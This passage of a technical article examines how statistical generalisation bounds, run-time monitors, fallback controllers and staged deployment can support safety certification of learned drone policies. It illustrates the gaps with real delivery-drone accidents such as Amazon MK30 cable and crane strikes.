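Correcting faults and testing again doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from a program whose failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. A developer who keeps retraining a policy on its failures would face the same difficulty, because the remaining kinds of failure become rarer and take longer to find.

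The table also contains an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli doubted that real-time systems would qualify, since slower systems usually take longer to test and somebody has to check each answer. A simulated drone avoids both problems if we count encounters instead of steering commands, because it has only ten encounters an hour and the simulator detects collisions automatically. At 0.01 seconds per run, the speed of the simple ground-vehicle simulator, 4.6 million runs would take about 13 hours on one machine.

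The obstacle is therefore events missing from the simulator, such as a bird strike or a loose cable, rather than the number of simulated runs. Showing that such events occur in fewer than one in a million flights would again take millions of real flights.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded that testing could not demonstrate the very high reliability that some software needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, which cites them, adds that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises this difficulty, even though it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems.

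### Three replies

One reply is to count evidence from before the test. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a partial belief, for instance a 90% probability that the collision rate is at most r₀. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this belief for the one that gives the most cautious answer. In the simplest case, after n encounters without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most r is no less than

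$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-r_0 n}}{\theta\, e^{-r_0 n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-r n}}$$

where θ is the initial probability and r₀ is smaller than r. Let r be one in a million and r₀ one in ten million. With θ = 90%, reaching 99% confidence takes 2.7 million encounters. With θ = 98%, it takes 0.8 million.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that strong prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. In this example, though, most of the reduction comes from being almost certain before the test begins. An assessor should ask what justifies 98% prior confidence in a neural network, and few developers could answer convincingly. The result is also a degree of belief about this particular policy, unlike the confidence level of a generalisation bound.

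The method originally dealt with systems such as nuclear protection, where testers expect no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) extends it to tests in which failures occur, because AI systems fail in operation.

A second reply is to use redundancy. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) pair a complex channel with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. The probability that the system fails is at most the failure probability of the complex channel multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, as Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) restate the result in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*.

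This multiplication is valid because whether the simple channel has a fault is settled before takeoff and doesn't depend on how difficult the next encounter is. Suppose a policy strays out of its flight corridor in one encounter in 1,000, and a short program that lands the drone at the boundary has a 1% probability of containing a fault. The drone then leaves the corridor without landing at most once in 100,000 encounters, as long as the position signal and motors work. The argument suits boundaries better than obstacles, since no simple program can react to a wire that the sensors miss.

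The third reply is to deploy in stages. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting circular problem, in which only large-scale deployment can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. Staged deployment solves this problem by exposing few people at first.

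For the delivery drone, the bound of 0.01 was just low enough for flights over the countryside. Flights over the town would require a collision rate of at most 0.0002, and demonstrating that rate takes about 23,000 encounters without a failure, or 2,300 flight hours. Twenty drones flying four hours a day could finish in a month. But the encounters must be independent and involve the same kinds of obstacle as the town. An early stage should therefore have fewer people below but the same kinds of obstacle, for example by flying through closed-off streets.

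Staging helps only if the policy already has a very low collision rate. To have an even chance of completing 23,000 encounters without a collision, the policy needs a true collision rate of about 0.00003, less than 1/300 of the original bound.

### What should the operator record?

*Bounding the Black Box* treats the certified failure rate as a baseline for a run-time monitor, which triggers a fallback when conditions leave the approved range. An operator can also compare this rate with the service record, but collisions should be too rare to give much warning. The safety filter intervenes more often, so its interventions are more informative if the log contains enough detail.

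Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a similar monitor for cars, which can allow or override a planned movement. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would be consistent with anywhere from zero to four missed dangers. They find that such coarse data can lead even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

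Intervening also destroys some of the evidence. If the drone brakes and doesn't crash, the operator doesn't know whether it would have crashed otherwise. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing what would have happened from data recorded before the intervention, although the answer depends on a simulation. The operator therefore needs to store sensor readings and proposed commands as well as outcomes.

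### Are present bounds too loose?

Current bounds are far too high for a policy that flies a drone over people with little else to protect them. Even at ten encounters an hour, the bound for the Swing would meet the target only if fewer than one collision in a million caused serious harm.

A bound is often too high for certification because the policy's true cost is high, rather than because the bound is loose. Kaindl and Kramer note that theoretical bounds for deep neural networks could exceed the measured error by orders of magnitude, but the bounds for drones and ground robots are much closer. With 10,000 training layouts, the simulated ground vehicle's bound was only about 0.013 above its true cost, but that cost was far too high for certification. The policy has to improve first, and then the size and realism of the test.

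Bounds are already more useful for a component with independent protection. Butler and Finelli saw only two ways out of their problem: accept a moderate reliability requirement, or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Protections make the first option possible for a component. The runway detector, for example, is allowed a failure rate of one in 10,000. Supporting that rate takes about 46,000 failure-free environments, which is practical in simulation and might be feasible in real flight for a large operator.

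Bounds are less useful for comparing designs, because two upper limits can't show which policy is better, as the ground vehicle's two training methods showed. Kaindl and Kramer suggest that bounds could help developers choose among models, because models with lower bounds tended to have lower measured errors. If developers can run both policies through the same new layouts, they should compare the results directly.

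Setting operating limits is probably the best use of these bounds today. The manufacturer could divide the wind into five ranges before testing and compute a separate bound for each. Each range would then need 618 failure-free environments to meet a limit of 0.01, instead of the 459 needed for a single bound, so that all five bounds hold together with 99% confidence. The authority could approve the drone only in the ranges that pass, and do the same for flight speed or the spacing between trees.

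## What if the drone is deployed somewhere unlike its training environments?

Suppose a manufacturer samples layouts from a sparse woodland on calm days and computes a bound of 0.01 on the drone's collision rate. An operator then flies the drone through a dense woodland on gusty days. The bound is still correct for the first woodland, but it doesn't limit the collision rate in the second. This mismatch is called distribution shift, because the manufacturer sampled from D and the drone now flies in environments from another distribution, D′.

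More data from the sparse woodland would not help. A larger sample brings the bound closer to the expected cost under D, but the operator needs to know the expected cost under D′, which could be anything up to 1. The 99% confidence doesn't apply to D′ either, because it describes samples from D.

### What changes between the two woodlands?

Both the obstacles and the wind are different, and testing one change at a time can miss the danger. Suppose the drone is 0.6 metres wide and aims for the middle of each gap. In the sparse woodland the gaps are 4 metres wide, which leaves 1.7 metres on each side of the drone. In the dense woodland they are 2 metres wide, which leaves 0.7 metres. The drone strays up to 0.2 metres from its path in calm air and up to 1 metre in gusts, so it can hit a tree only when the woodland is dense and the wind is gusty.

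| | Calm | Gusty |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse woodland | Always clears the trees | Always clears the trees |
| Dense woodland | Always clears the trees | Can hit a tree |

A developer who tested dense woodland in calm air and sparse woodland in gusts would find no problem.

Sensing can change even if the trees and the wind stay the same. A dense canopy lets in less light, so a depth camera may miss thin branches that it detected in the sparse woodland.

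The simulator's collision predictions may also be less accurate in a new environment, even though the simulator hasn't changed. If it misplaces the drone by 0.6 metres, it still predicts correctly in calm air among sparse trees, where the drone has 1.7 metres to spare. Among dense trees, the same error can make it miss a collision.

### A bound that allows for some shift

Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to distributions that are not too far from D. They measure the distance with the same KL divergence that compares posterior and prior in the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, but they apply it to environments:

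$$\mathrm{KL}(D'\|D) = \sum_E D'(E)\,\ln\frac{D'(E)}{D(E)} \le B$$

The developer has to supply B. The rest follows from a short argument:

1. Sort all environments into those where the drone crashes and those where it doesn't. Sorting discards detail, so it can't make D and D′ easier to tell apart. The divergence between the two crash rates is therefore at most B.
2. Compute an ordinary upper limit c on the expected cost under D.
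3. Find the largest cost c′ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(c'\|c) \le B$$

This c′ is the distributionally robust bound. It holds for every D′ within the limit, with the same confidence as the ordinary bound. It also applies to graded costs and to a policy drawn at random. The third step doesn't depend on how the developer obtained c, so the developer can also apply it to a held-out bound.

### The ground robot among larger cylinders

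Majumdar's group tested the method on their simulated ground vehicle. They changed only the radius of the cylinders, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 metres and was the same for every cylinder in a layout. Small radii were more common in training, while all radii in the range were equally likely in the test, which raised the average radius by 11 centimetres. Because the researchers chose both distributions, they could calculate the divergence between them exactly, and it was 0.0819.

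| Training layouts | Ordinary bound, old radii | Robust bound, new radii | Estimated cost, new radii | Ordinary bound after sampling the new radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

With 5,000 layouts, the robust bound was 0.197 and the estimated cost was 0.082. The ordinary bound of 0.070 was too low for the new radii, so the correction was necessary. But it was much larger than this shift required, because the robust bound must hold for every distribution with the same divergence, including one that adds only layouts where the vehicle crashes.

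More data from the old distribution can't remove this excess. With a cost of about 0.054 under the old radii, the robust bound would level off near 0.17 even with unlimited training layouts. Sampling the new distribution works much better. An ordinary bound from 500 layouts with the new radii was 0.170, lower than the robust bound from 10,000 layouts with the old ones. A manufacturer who can get even a modest number of independent layouts from the dense woodland should therefore compute a bound from those instead of applying a robust bound from the sparse one.

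The small value of B also depends on all the cylinders in a layout having the same radius. If each of 30 cylinders had its own independently drawn radius, the divergences would add up to about 2.46, even though the average radius would still change by 11 centimetres. The ordinary bound of 0.070 would then become a robust bound of about 0.97. Real trees vary in thickness, so a realistic description of a forest could easily produce a divergence this large.

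### What does the correction do to a small bound?

The correction is most damaging at the low rates that certification requires. The next table applies the third step to different limits.

| Limit under D | Robust limit, B = 0.0819 |
|---|---|
| 0.070 | 0.194 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 |

A crash rate limit of 0.001 rises to about 0.032, so the drone could crash 32 times as often. A limit of one in a million rises to about one in a hundred, which loses nearly all the benefit of demonstrating the lower rate. This happens because a small divergence allows about 3% of the probability to shift onto layouts that were previously very rare. If the policy crashes in those layouts, they account for most of the new crash rate.

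B would have to be below about 0.0004 to keep a limit of 0.001 from more than doubling. Even an analyst who knew both distributions exactly would need on the order of 10,000 sampled environments to detect a shift that small reliably.

### Who could justify B for real terrain and weather?

The researchers knew both distributions in the ground robot experiment, but nobody knows the distributions for two real woodlands. A developer might try to estimate B from something measurable, such as wind speed. If wind speeds follow a bell curve and only the average changes, the divergence is half the square of the change, measured in standard deviations. A B of 0.0819 then allows the average to rise by about 0.4 standard deviations. If it rose by a full standard deviation, B would be 0.5 and a limit of 0.001 would become about 0.13.

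A figure calculated from wind speed alone can understate the true divergence but not overstate it, because summarizing two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. For example, two woodlands with the same winds and the same number of trees per hectare may still differ in how the trees cluster. Measurements like these can therefore show that a proposed B is too small, but not that it is large enough.

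Conditions that never occurred in the sample are even harder to handle. If D contains no gusts above 5 m/s and D′ contains some, however rarely, the divergence is infinite and no value of B works. The method of Majumdar's group also extends to other measures of distance, such as the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of environments, and the expected cost can't rise by more than this amount. If gusts above 5 m/s made up 1% of the new winds and nothing else changed, the expected cost could rise by at most about 0.01, but someone would still have to show that these gusts make up only 1%.

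Sometimes good weather records do justify a value of B, but they then allow a better method. Suppose the wind is calm, breezy or gusty, and the policy's collision rates are the same in both places:

| Wind | Collision rate | Share in the sample | Share in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 70% | 50% |
| Breezy | 3% | 25% | 30% |
| Gusty | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The expected cost is 0.0245 in the sample and 0.054 in operation. The divergence between the two columns of shares is 0.164, so the robust bound would be about 0.155. A developer who knows the shares in operation can use them to weight the three collision rates and get 0.054, as with the lighting conditions in the refuelling example. Both calculations assume that only the shares have changed.

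B may be more useful as a measure of how much shift a policy can tolerate. If the limit is 0.001 and the authority requires 0.01, the margin disappears once B exceeds 0.014. In the bell-curve example, that is a rise in average wind of only 0.17 standard deviations. The calculation doesn't show that the real shift is smaller, but an authority can use it to see how confident the manufacturer would have to be that conditions haven't changed.

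### Errors in the simulator

The robust bound compares distributions of environments and assumes that a given environment always leads to the same cost. A simulator error breaks that assumption. If the real drone responds to commands more slowly than the simulated one, it may crash in a layout that the simulated drone crossed. The bound could then be wrong even if the layouts come from exactly the sampled distribution, with a divergence of zero.

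A developer can treat some of these errors as part of the environment, for instance by drawing the drone's mass and response time at random in each rollout. The bound then covers variation in mass and response time, provided they follow the sampled distribution. It doesn't cover effects that the simulator leaves out, such as eddies behind trees.

The method in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* protects against a different error, an unrealistic generator of layouts, because it uses the generated layouts only for the prior. It has three steps:

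1. A program generates 50 sets of artificial layouts, with 50 layouts in each set.
2. The developer trains one policy on each set and gives the 50 policies equal prior weight.
3. The developer runs all 50 policies in the real layouts and chooses the weights that minimise the PAC-Bayes bound.

The researchers compared this with Veer and Majumdar's method, which splits one sample between the prior and the bound. They used a simulated quadrotor that makes up to 12 manoeuvres in a tunnel with 23 cylinders. In the version below, their generator placed 30 cylinders instead.

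| Target layouts used for the bound | Bound, generated prior | Bound, split sample | Estimated cost, generated prior | Estimated cost, split sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.92% | 29.82% | 13.81% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.60% | 26.02% | 13.81% | 18.34% |
| 4,480 | 16.76% | 21.52% | 13.86% | 18.43% |

(For the split sample, the count includes the layouts used for the prior. The cost is the share of manoeuvres that the drone fails to complete, so these are not collision rates.)

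The generated prior improved the policy as well as the bound. The researchers tried generators with 10 to 30 cylinders per layout, and the bounds generally improved as the number rose, even beyond the 23 in the target layouts. Training on harder layouts apparently helped more than training on layouts that matched the target. With only 980 target layouts, even the least accurate generators gave a better bound than splitting the sample.

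But the "real" layouts in the drone experiment also came from a simulator, with the same simulated dynamics and camera. The experiment shows that the method tolerates a wrong number of cylinders, but doesn't test whether it tolerates errors in the simulated dynamics or camera. Only the study's grasping experiment used hardware. A robot arm whose policy had a guaranteed success rate of 94.6% in simulation picked up ten real mugs in 29 of 30 attempts. An arm with a true success rate of 90% would do at least that well about 18% of the time, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

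The most direct remedy is to fly the drone in some of the sampled layouts and compare each flight with its simulated copy. The real collision rate can't exceed the simulated one by more than the share of layouts where the two disagree. To show with 99% confidence that this share is at most 2%, the developer needs 228 independent layouts without a disagreement, and then adds 0.02 to the bound on the simulated collision rate. These flights must take place in the conditions of the intended operation, because agreement in calm air is little evidence that the simulator models gusts correctly.

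### A bound for drones with false position data

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, study a shift in what the drone senses. Their simulated drone has to reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles, but its satellite receiver reports a false position. They train the policy on increasingly distorted observations, then test it with kinds of error absent from training.

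Their bound relies on the critic, a neural network that predicts the total reward still to come. The critic's temporal-difference error is the gap between its prediction at one step and the reward it then receives plus its prediction at the next step. In outline, the bound is

$$|J' - \hat{J}| \le \text{Rad} + C\,W + \text{sampling error}$$

Here J′ is the expected total reward in the new conditions, and Ĵ is the average total reward over n flights in the last stage of training. Rad grows with the flexibility of the set of policies. W is a distance between the temporal-difference errors in the two conditions. The constant C depends on how sharply the rewards and the critic's predictions can change.

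The idea is attractive because it doesn't require a description of the new environments, but similar critic errors don't guarantee similar performance. Suppose the drone earns a total reward of 10 on every flight in calm air and −100 on every flight in wind, and the critic predicts both correctly. The critic's errors are zero in both conditions, so W is zero, although the drone performs far worse in wind.

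The proof does not cover such cases because it reverses a standard inequality. A smooth calculation gives similar results when applied to similar sets of conditions, but the proof uses the converse, that similar results imply similar conditions. Without that step, the bound on performance under unseen conditions is unsupported. The proof could perhaps be repaired by assuming that different conditions always produce different errors, but somebody would have to check this assumption for each drone.

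Even a repaired bound might be too loose to use. Panda and colleagues estimate the smoothness limits it requires from sampled pairs of states. These estimates can be too low because the steepest changes may lie between the samples. For one robustly trained critic, the estimates were 0.505 for the reward and 6.047 for the critic's predictions. With 500 steps per flight and a typical weight of 0.99 for each step relative to the one before, C would be about 645. A distance W of only 0.1 would then allow the total reward to change by about 64.

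The experimental results are better than the theory. With a constant error in position, the adapted policy reached its target in about 99 to 100% of flights, compared with 20 to 24% for the best competing robust method. A policy with no special training also did better than several of the robust ones, so preparing a policy for one kind of shift can evidently make it worse at handling another.

These success rates aren't evidence about collisions, because a flight counted as a success if the drone reached its target within 500 steps. The researchers also appear to have chosen among three versions of their policy partly by testing them with a false position.

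### Can the drone detect that conditions have changed?

If nobody can limit the shift in advance, a run-time monitor might detect it. The simplest monitor measures a condition directly. For example, an approval for winds up to 5 m/s can require estimating the wind speed and switching to a fallback when it exceeds 5 m/s. But this detects only the changes that somebody thought to measure, so a wind monitor would miss a change in the spacing of the trees.

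Farid and colleagues detect a harmful shift from its effect on cost, whatever the cause. After n flights in the new conditions, they compare the average cost with the bound from training. One version of their detector raises an alarm if

$$\text{average cost} - \text{bound} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} > 0$$

The square root allows for chance variation in the new flights. The false alarm rate is at most δ + δ′, where 1 − δ is the confidence of the original bound. The detector uses a second calculation to identify safe conditions, with a separate limit on the rate of false all-clears. If neither result is certain enough, the detector returns "unknown".

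The new detector's main advantage is that it rarely raises an alarm over harmless changes. An operator who had to land after every false alarm would soon switch the detector off. In one simulated test, the researchers placed four obstacles at random positions, which changed the layouts but barely changed the policy's cost. Their detector flagged 0.1% of the ten-flight batches as unfamiliar, while two common detectors that look only at the output of the policy's neural network flagged 100% and 98.6%.

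The common detectors could also miss a harmful change, such as the fan's wind in the Swing tests, which the depth images didn't show.

In those tests, the new detector detected the fan at full power but missed the narrower gaps, because the square-root allowance is large for only ten flights. With a total false-alarm limit of 5% (δ = 0.01 plus δ′ = 0.04), the allowance for ten flights is 0.40. Detecting an excess cost of 0.1 takes about 160 flights. If a delivery drone's collision rate rose from a guaranteed 0.01 to 0.05, detecting the change would take about 1,000 encounters, including about 50 crashes.

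An exact binomial test is much faster for an all-or-nothing cost. At a collision rate of 0.01, the probability of three or more crashes in 80 encounters is less than 5%, so the test would raise an alarm at three crashes. At a rate of 0.05, it would raise an alarm 77% of the time, but the drone would crash four times on average over the 80 encounters. A graded cost such as the Swing's clearance is better suited to monitoring because near misses also count, so the operator may get an alarm before anything breaks.

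"Unknown" doesn't count as a miss under the limit on false all-clears, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would meet the limit and be useless. The real detector may come close to this when the policy is good, because it declares conditions safe only if the new flights are convincingly better than the training flights. After ten flights, that requires evidence that the training cost was at least 0.40. With a training cost of 0.1, an all-clear would take about 160 flights, even if all of them were perfect. The operator therefore needs a rule for "unknown", and for a drone flying over people the safest rule is to treat it as an alarm.

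Developers can accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer false all-clears, or the reverse. In a setting meant for safety-critical use, Farid's group allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 90% to limit false all-clears to 10%. They designed the detector for a single batch of flights and left continuous monitoring to future work. If an operator checks twenty separate batches, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

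### Can a warning come before the crash?

A detector that relies on past costs gives no advance warning on the first dangerous flight. A failure predictor is meant to give one. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* tests a predictor for the Swing, both in a standard setting and with hidden obstacles, and sets separate limits on missed and false warnings.

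Missed crashes and false warnings need separate limits because crashes are rare. If a drone crashes on 2% of its flights, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 98% of the time but misses every crash. A predictor that misses 5% of crashes and gives a false warning on 5% of safe flights has a different problem. In 1,000 flights, it would correctly warn of 19 of the 20 crashes but also give 49 false warnings, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct.

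Bounding the share of crashes that the predictor misses also requires many examples of crashes. A policy that crashes 2% of the time would crash in only about 200 of 10,000 layouts. If the predictor caught all 200 in a held-out test, the developer could claim with 99% confidence that it misses at most 2.3% of crashes.

More importantly, this limit is itself a generalisation bound, so it applies only to the distribution the examples came from. A failure predictor trained on crashes in calm air may miss one caused by a gust. The same distribution shift can therefore cause the policy to fail and the predictor to miss the failure.

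Conformal prediction, a family of methods based on ranking, can limit false alarms without a model of what causes a crash. Suppose a developer flies the drone in 999 environments from D and scores how unusual the first few images of each flight look. A new flight in an environment from D is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten most unusual. An alarm that sounds when a flight ranks in the top ten therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaged over possible sets of 999 calibration flights. The alarm can sound within the first second of a flight. However, it isn't guaranteed to detect a harmful shift, and unusual but harmless images will also trigger it.

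Whichever method gives the warning, it has to come early enough for the drone to act. Wind that makes a warning necessary can also make the drone take longer to stop. The braking drone discussed earlier needs 1.7 seconds and 4.2 metres to stop from 5 m/s in calm air, but 5 seconds and 12.5 metres in a tailwind. A depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, like the one on the simulated ground vehicle, would detect a tree early enough in calm air but not in the tailwind.

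### When does switching to a simpler controller help?

Farid's group suggests that a drone in unfamiliar conditions could use a very cautious policy or stop operating. Either response assumes that something safer than the learned policy is available. Let c be the learned policy's collision rate in the new conditions, m the share of collisions that the monitor misses, and a its rate of false alarms. If the fallback crashes in a fraction f of the flights where it takes over, the overall collision rate is

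$$c\,m + \big[\,c\,(1-m) + (1-c)\,a\,\big]\,f$$

Suppose the policy would crash on 10% of flights in the gusty woodland, and the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 5%.

| Collision rate of the fallback | Overall collision rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 11.7% |

A good fallback reduces collisions by a factor of about 16. With a poor one, the drone crashes more often than it would without a monitor, because false alarms switch control to the fallback on flights that would have been safe.

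Wind can easily make a fallback this poor. Hovering doesn't work if the drone lacks the thrust to hold its position, and landing is dangerous if it can't find clear ground among the trees. Returning to the start may take too much energy. A drone with an airspeed of 10 m/s and a tailwind of 7 m/s covers a kilometre in about one minute but needs more than five minutes to fly back, so it won't get home if it turns round with half its battery left.

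The fallback therefore needs its own evidence, which must cover conditions beyond those approved for the learned policy. A worst-case guarantee for disturbances within a stated limit, like the one from funnels, works here because it doesn't depend on how often each wind occurs. The drone still needs a clear path or a place to land. The developer can also fly the complete system, with the monitor and fallback switched on, in environments sampled from the harsher conditions, and compute a held-out bound from those flights.

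The monitor must also trigger the fallback early enough for the drone to land within the fallback's own limits. Suppose the learned policy is approved for wind up to 5 m/s and the fallback, a landing controller, for wind up to 10 m/s. If a storm front raises the wind by 0.25 m/s every second and landing takes 30 seconds, the wind will rise by 7.5 m/s during the descent. The drone therefore has to start landing by the time the wind reaches 2.5 m/s, which is half the learned policy's limit.

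## What does a valid bound still not cover?

Even if a delivery drone meets exactly the mix of sites that its manufacturer sampled, a valid bound of 1% limits only its average collision rate. The bound doesn't show where the collisions happen, how much harm they do, or whether they happen one at a time or all at once. It also doesn't cover motor failures if no motor failed in the rollouts.

Several drone accidents and investigations from 2025 and 2026 illustrate these gaps. None of the published accounts attributes an accident to a learned policy, but a drone that uses such a policy could fail in the same ways.

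### Thin wires at one site in fifty

Imagine that 2% of delivery sites have a thin wire overhead. The drone collides on half of its flights to those sites and never collides anywhere else:

$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.01$$

The bound of 1% is valid, but a customer with a wire over the garden faces a collision rate of 50%.

Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have hit thin cables at least twice. One clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, just after a delivery, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). Another hit a fibre-optic cable on 20 November 2026 as it took off from a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. The customer saw beforehand that the drone was under a wire and would rise into it.

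Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that Amazon's drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, so the average rate of cable strikes is probably very low. The rate among take-offs beneath a cable could be far higher, and Amazon has not published it. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, the head of a company that coordinates drone traffic said that maps of some low-altitude locations aren't good enough, and suggested more detection on the aircraft itself.

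A developer who suspects a problem with wires can compute a separate bound for wire sites, but this needs more data. A failure-free test at 459 random sites supports an overall bound of 1% at 99% confidence. Only about nine of those sites would have wires, and nine successes support a bound of 40% for wire sites. A random sample would need about 23,000 sites to include 459 with wires.

Looking for wire sites and drawing a random sample of them takes much less work. For the bounds on sites with and without wires to hold together at 99% confidence, the developer needs 528 failure-free sites of each kind, or 1,056 in total. But the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Five features, such as wires, glass and poor light, make 32 combinations, and a 1% bound for each would take about 26,000 sites. The developer also can't set separate bounds for features that nobody has thought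 of.

The guarantee proposed by Schnitzer and colleagues limits the share of bad sites without requiring a list of groups, but it helps here only if the required share of good sites is high enough. The drone in this example succeeds at least 95% of the time on 98% of sites, so it would satisfy a requirement for 90% of sites despite its problem with wires. A requirement for 99% of sites would exclude it, but testing that requirement takes at least 459 sites with many runs at each. The result also wouldn't show that wires caused the failures.

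### Harms that the cost leaves out

A cost of 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise treats very different events alike, and gives some harmful events no cost at all.

| Event | Collision cost | What another cost could measure |
|---|---|---|
| The drone hits a wall with nobody nearby | 1 | Damage, including fire |
| It passes half a metre from a child | 0 | Smallest distance to a person |
| It drops a parcel into a river | 0 | Whether the customer received the parcel |
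| It films a family through a window | 0 | Seconds of footage in which people are identifiable |

Leaving a harm out of the cost function can make that harm more common. Suppose a drone can follow a street, where it hits a lamp post on 0.5% of flights, or cross back gardens, where it hits something on 0.2% of flights but passes close to bedroom windows. If the cost function counts only collisions, training that minimises it will send the drone through the gardens.

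Counting crashed drones can also rank accidents in the wrong order of severity. In Sydney, 89 light-show drones were lost in one evening in May 2026, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, or ATSB (2026), lists no injuries. At a 2024 show in Orlando, one drone hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45 mph, and he needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives these details from the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

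A cost that counts only injuries would leave out near misses. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* reports that a witness in Sydney said a drone fell within metres of people he was with. In Huntington Woods, a woman walking by filmed an MK30 drone moments before it crashed. Near misses can also easily be missing from service records. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report incidents that involve serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

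A cost based only on delivery can miss other failures during a flight. It would have recorded the Huntington Woods flight as a success, because the parcel arrived.

Drones can disturb people with noise and invade their privacy even when every flight goes as planned. Residents of College Station, Texas, called the MK30 "noisy" and an "invasion of our personal space", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A developer could bound the share of flights that record identifiable people, but not what the company later does with the footage. Controlling that use requires rules on access and deletion, and someone to check that the company follows them. EASA covers privacy in an ethics-based assessment, separate from learning assurance.

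Bounding several costs separately takes much less extra data than bounding several groups separately, because the same flights can supply data for every cost. To bound the rate of one kind of harm at 1% with 99% confidence, a developer needs 459 environments in which it never occurs. For 1% bounds on four kinds of harm to hold together at the same confidence, the developer needs 597 environments in which none of the four occurs. Adding the harms into one weighted score would hide how much each contributes, much as the fractional cost in the wind study hid the collision rate. A 1% limit is far too high for serious injuries, so those still need the injury calculation from the certification case.

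### Where the rollout ends

A bound covers only rollouts of a stated length. Vincent and colleagues fix the time horizon in advance and assume that nothing carries over from one rollout to the next.

Both cable strikes happened on take-off after a delivery. If the developer had ended each rollout when the parcel reached the ground, both flights would have had a cost of 0. A delivery drone's rollout should therefore run from take-off at the depot until the drone is back and its propellers have stopped.

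Drones also accumulate wear over successive flights. A simulator that starts every flight with a new battery and undamaged propellers gives a bound only for drones in that condition. The developer can include wear by drawing each simulated flight's starting condition from the fleet's maintenance records, but needs a new bound if the operator later keeps batteries in service longer.

### Many crashes at once

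With the wire sites above, 1,000 flights would produce an average of ten collisions whether they went to 1,000 independently drawn sites or all went to one randomly drawn site. With 1,000 sites, the total would usually be close to ten, and the chance of more than 20 would be below 1 in 500. With one site, there would be a 98% chance of no collisions and a 2% chance of about 500.

Let K be the number of collisions in m flights, p the collision rate and ρ the correlation between any two flights. Then

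$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = m\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[\,1 + (m-1)\,\rho\,\big]$$

The correlation doesn't affect the average number of collisions, mp, but it can greatly increase the spread. When flights go to the same site, with or without wires, ρ is about 0.49, which raises the standard deviation from about 3 collisions to 70. An operator would normally stop flying well before 500 crashes, so the damage depends on how quickly somebody notices the first one.

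In Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane nine minutes apart. The NTSB's narratives, which Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) reproduces, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Ground crews scan the area and find no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone's data stop near the crane |
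| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the depot |
| 09:58 | Contact with the second drone ends near the crane |

The second drone was still at the depot seven minutes after the first one's data stopped, so a rule halting departures after an unexplained loss of contact could have prevented the second collision. Weather is an unlikely explanation, since NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the board's records, lists calm wind and ten-mile visibility.

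The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that the two crashes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". The crashes point to a shared cause, but they are weak evidence about the fleet's long-run collision rate. A second flight into the same crane adds little information about other places. Amazon said its review found no fault in the drones or their technology, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. Amazon still added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

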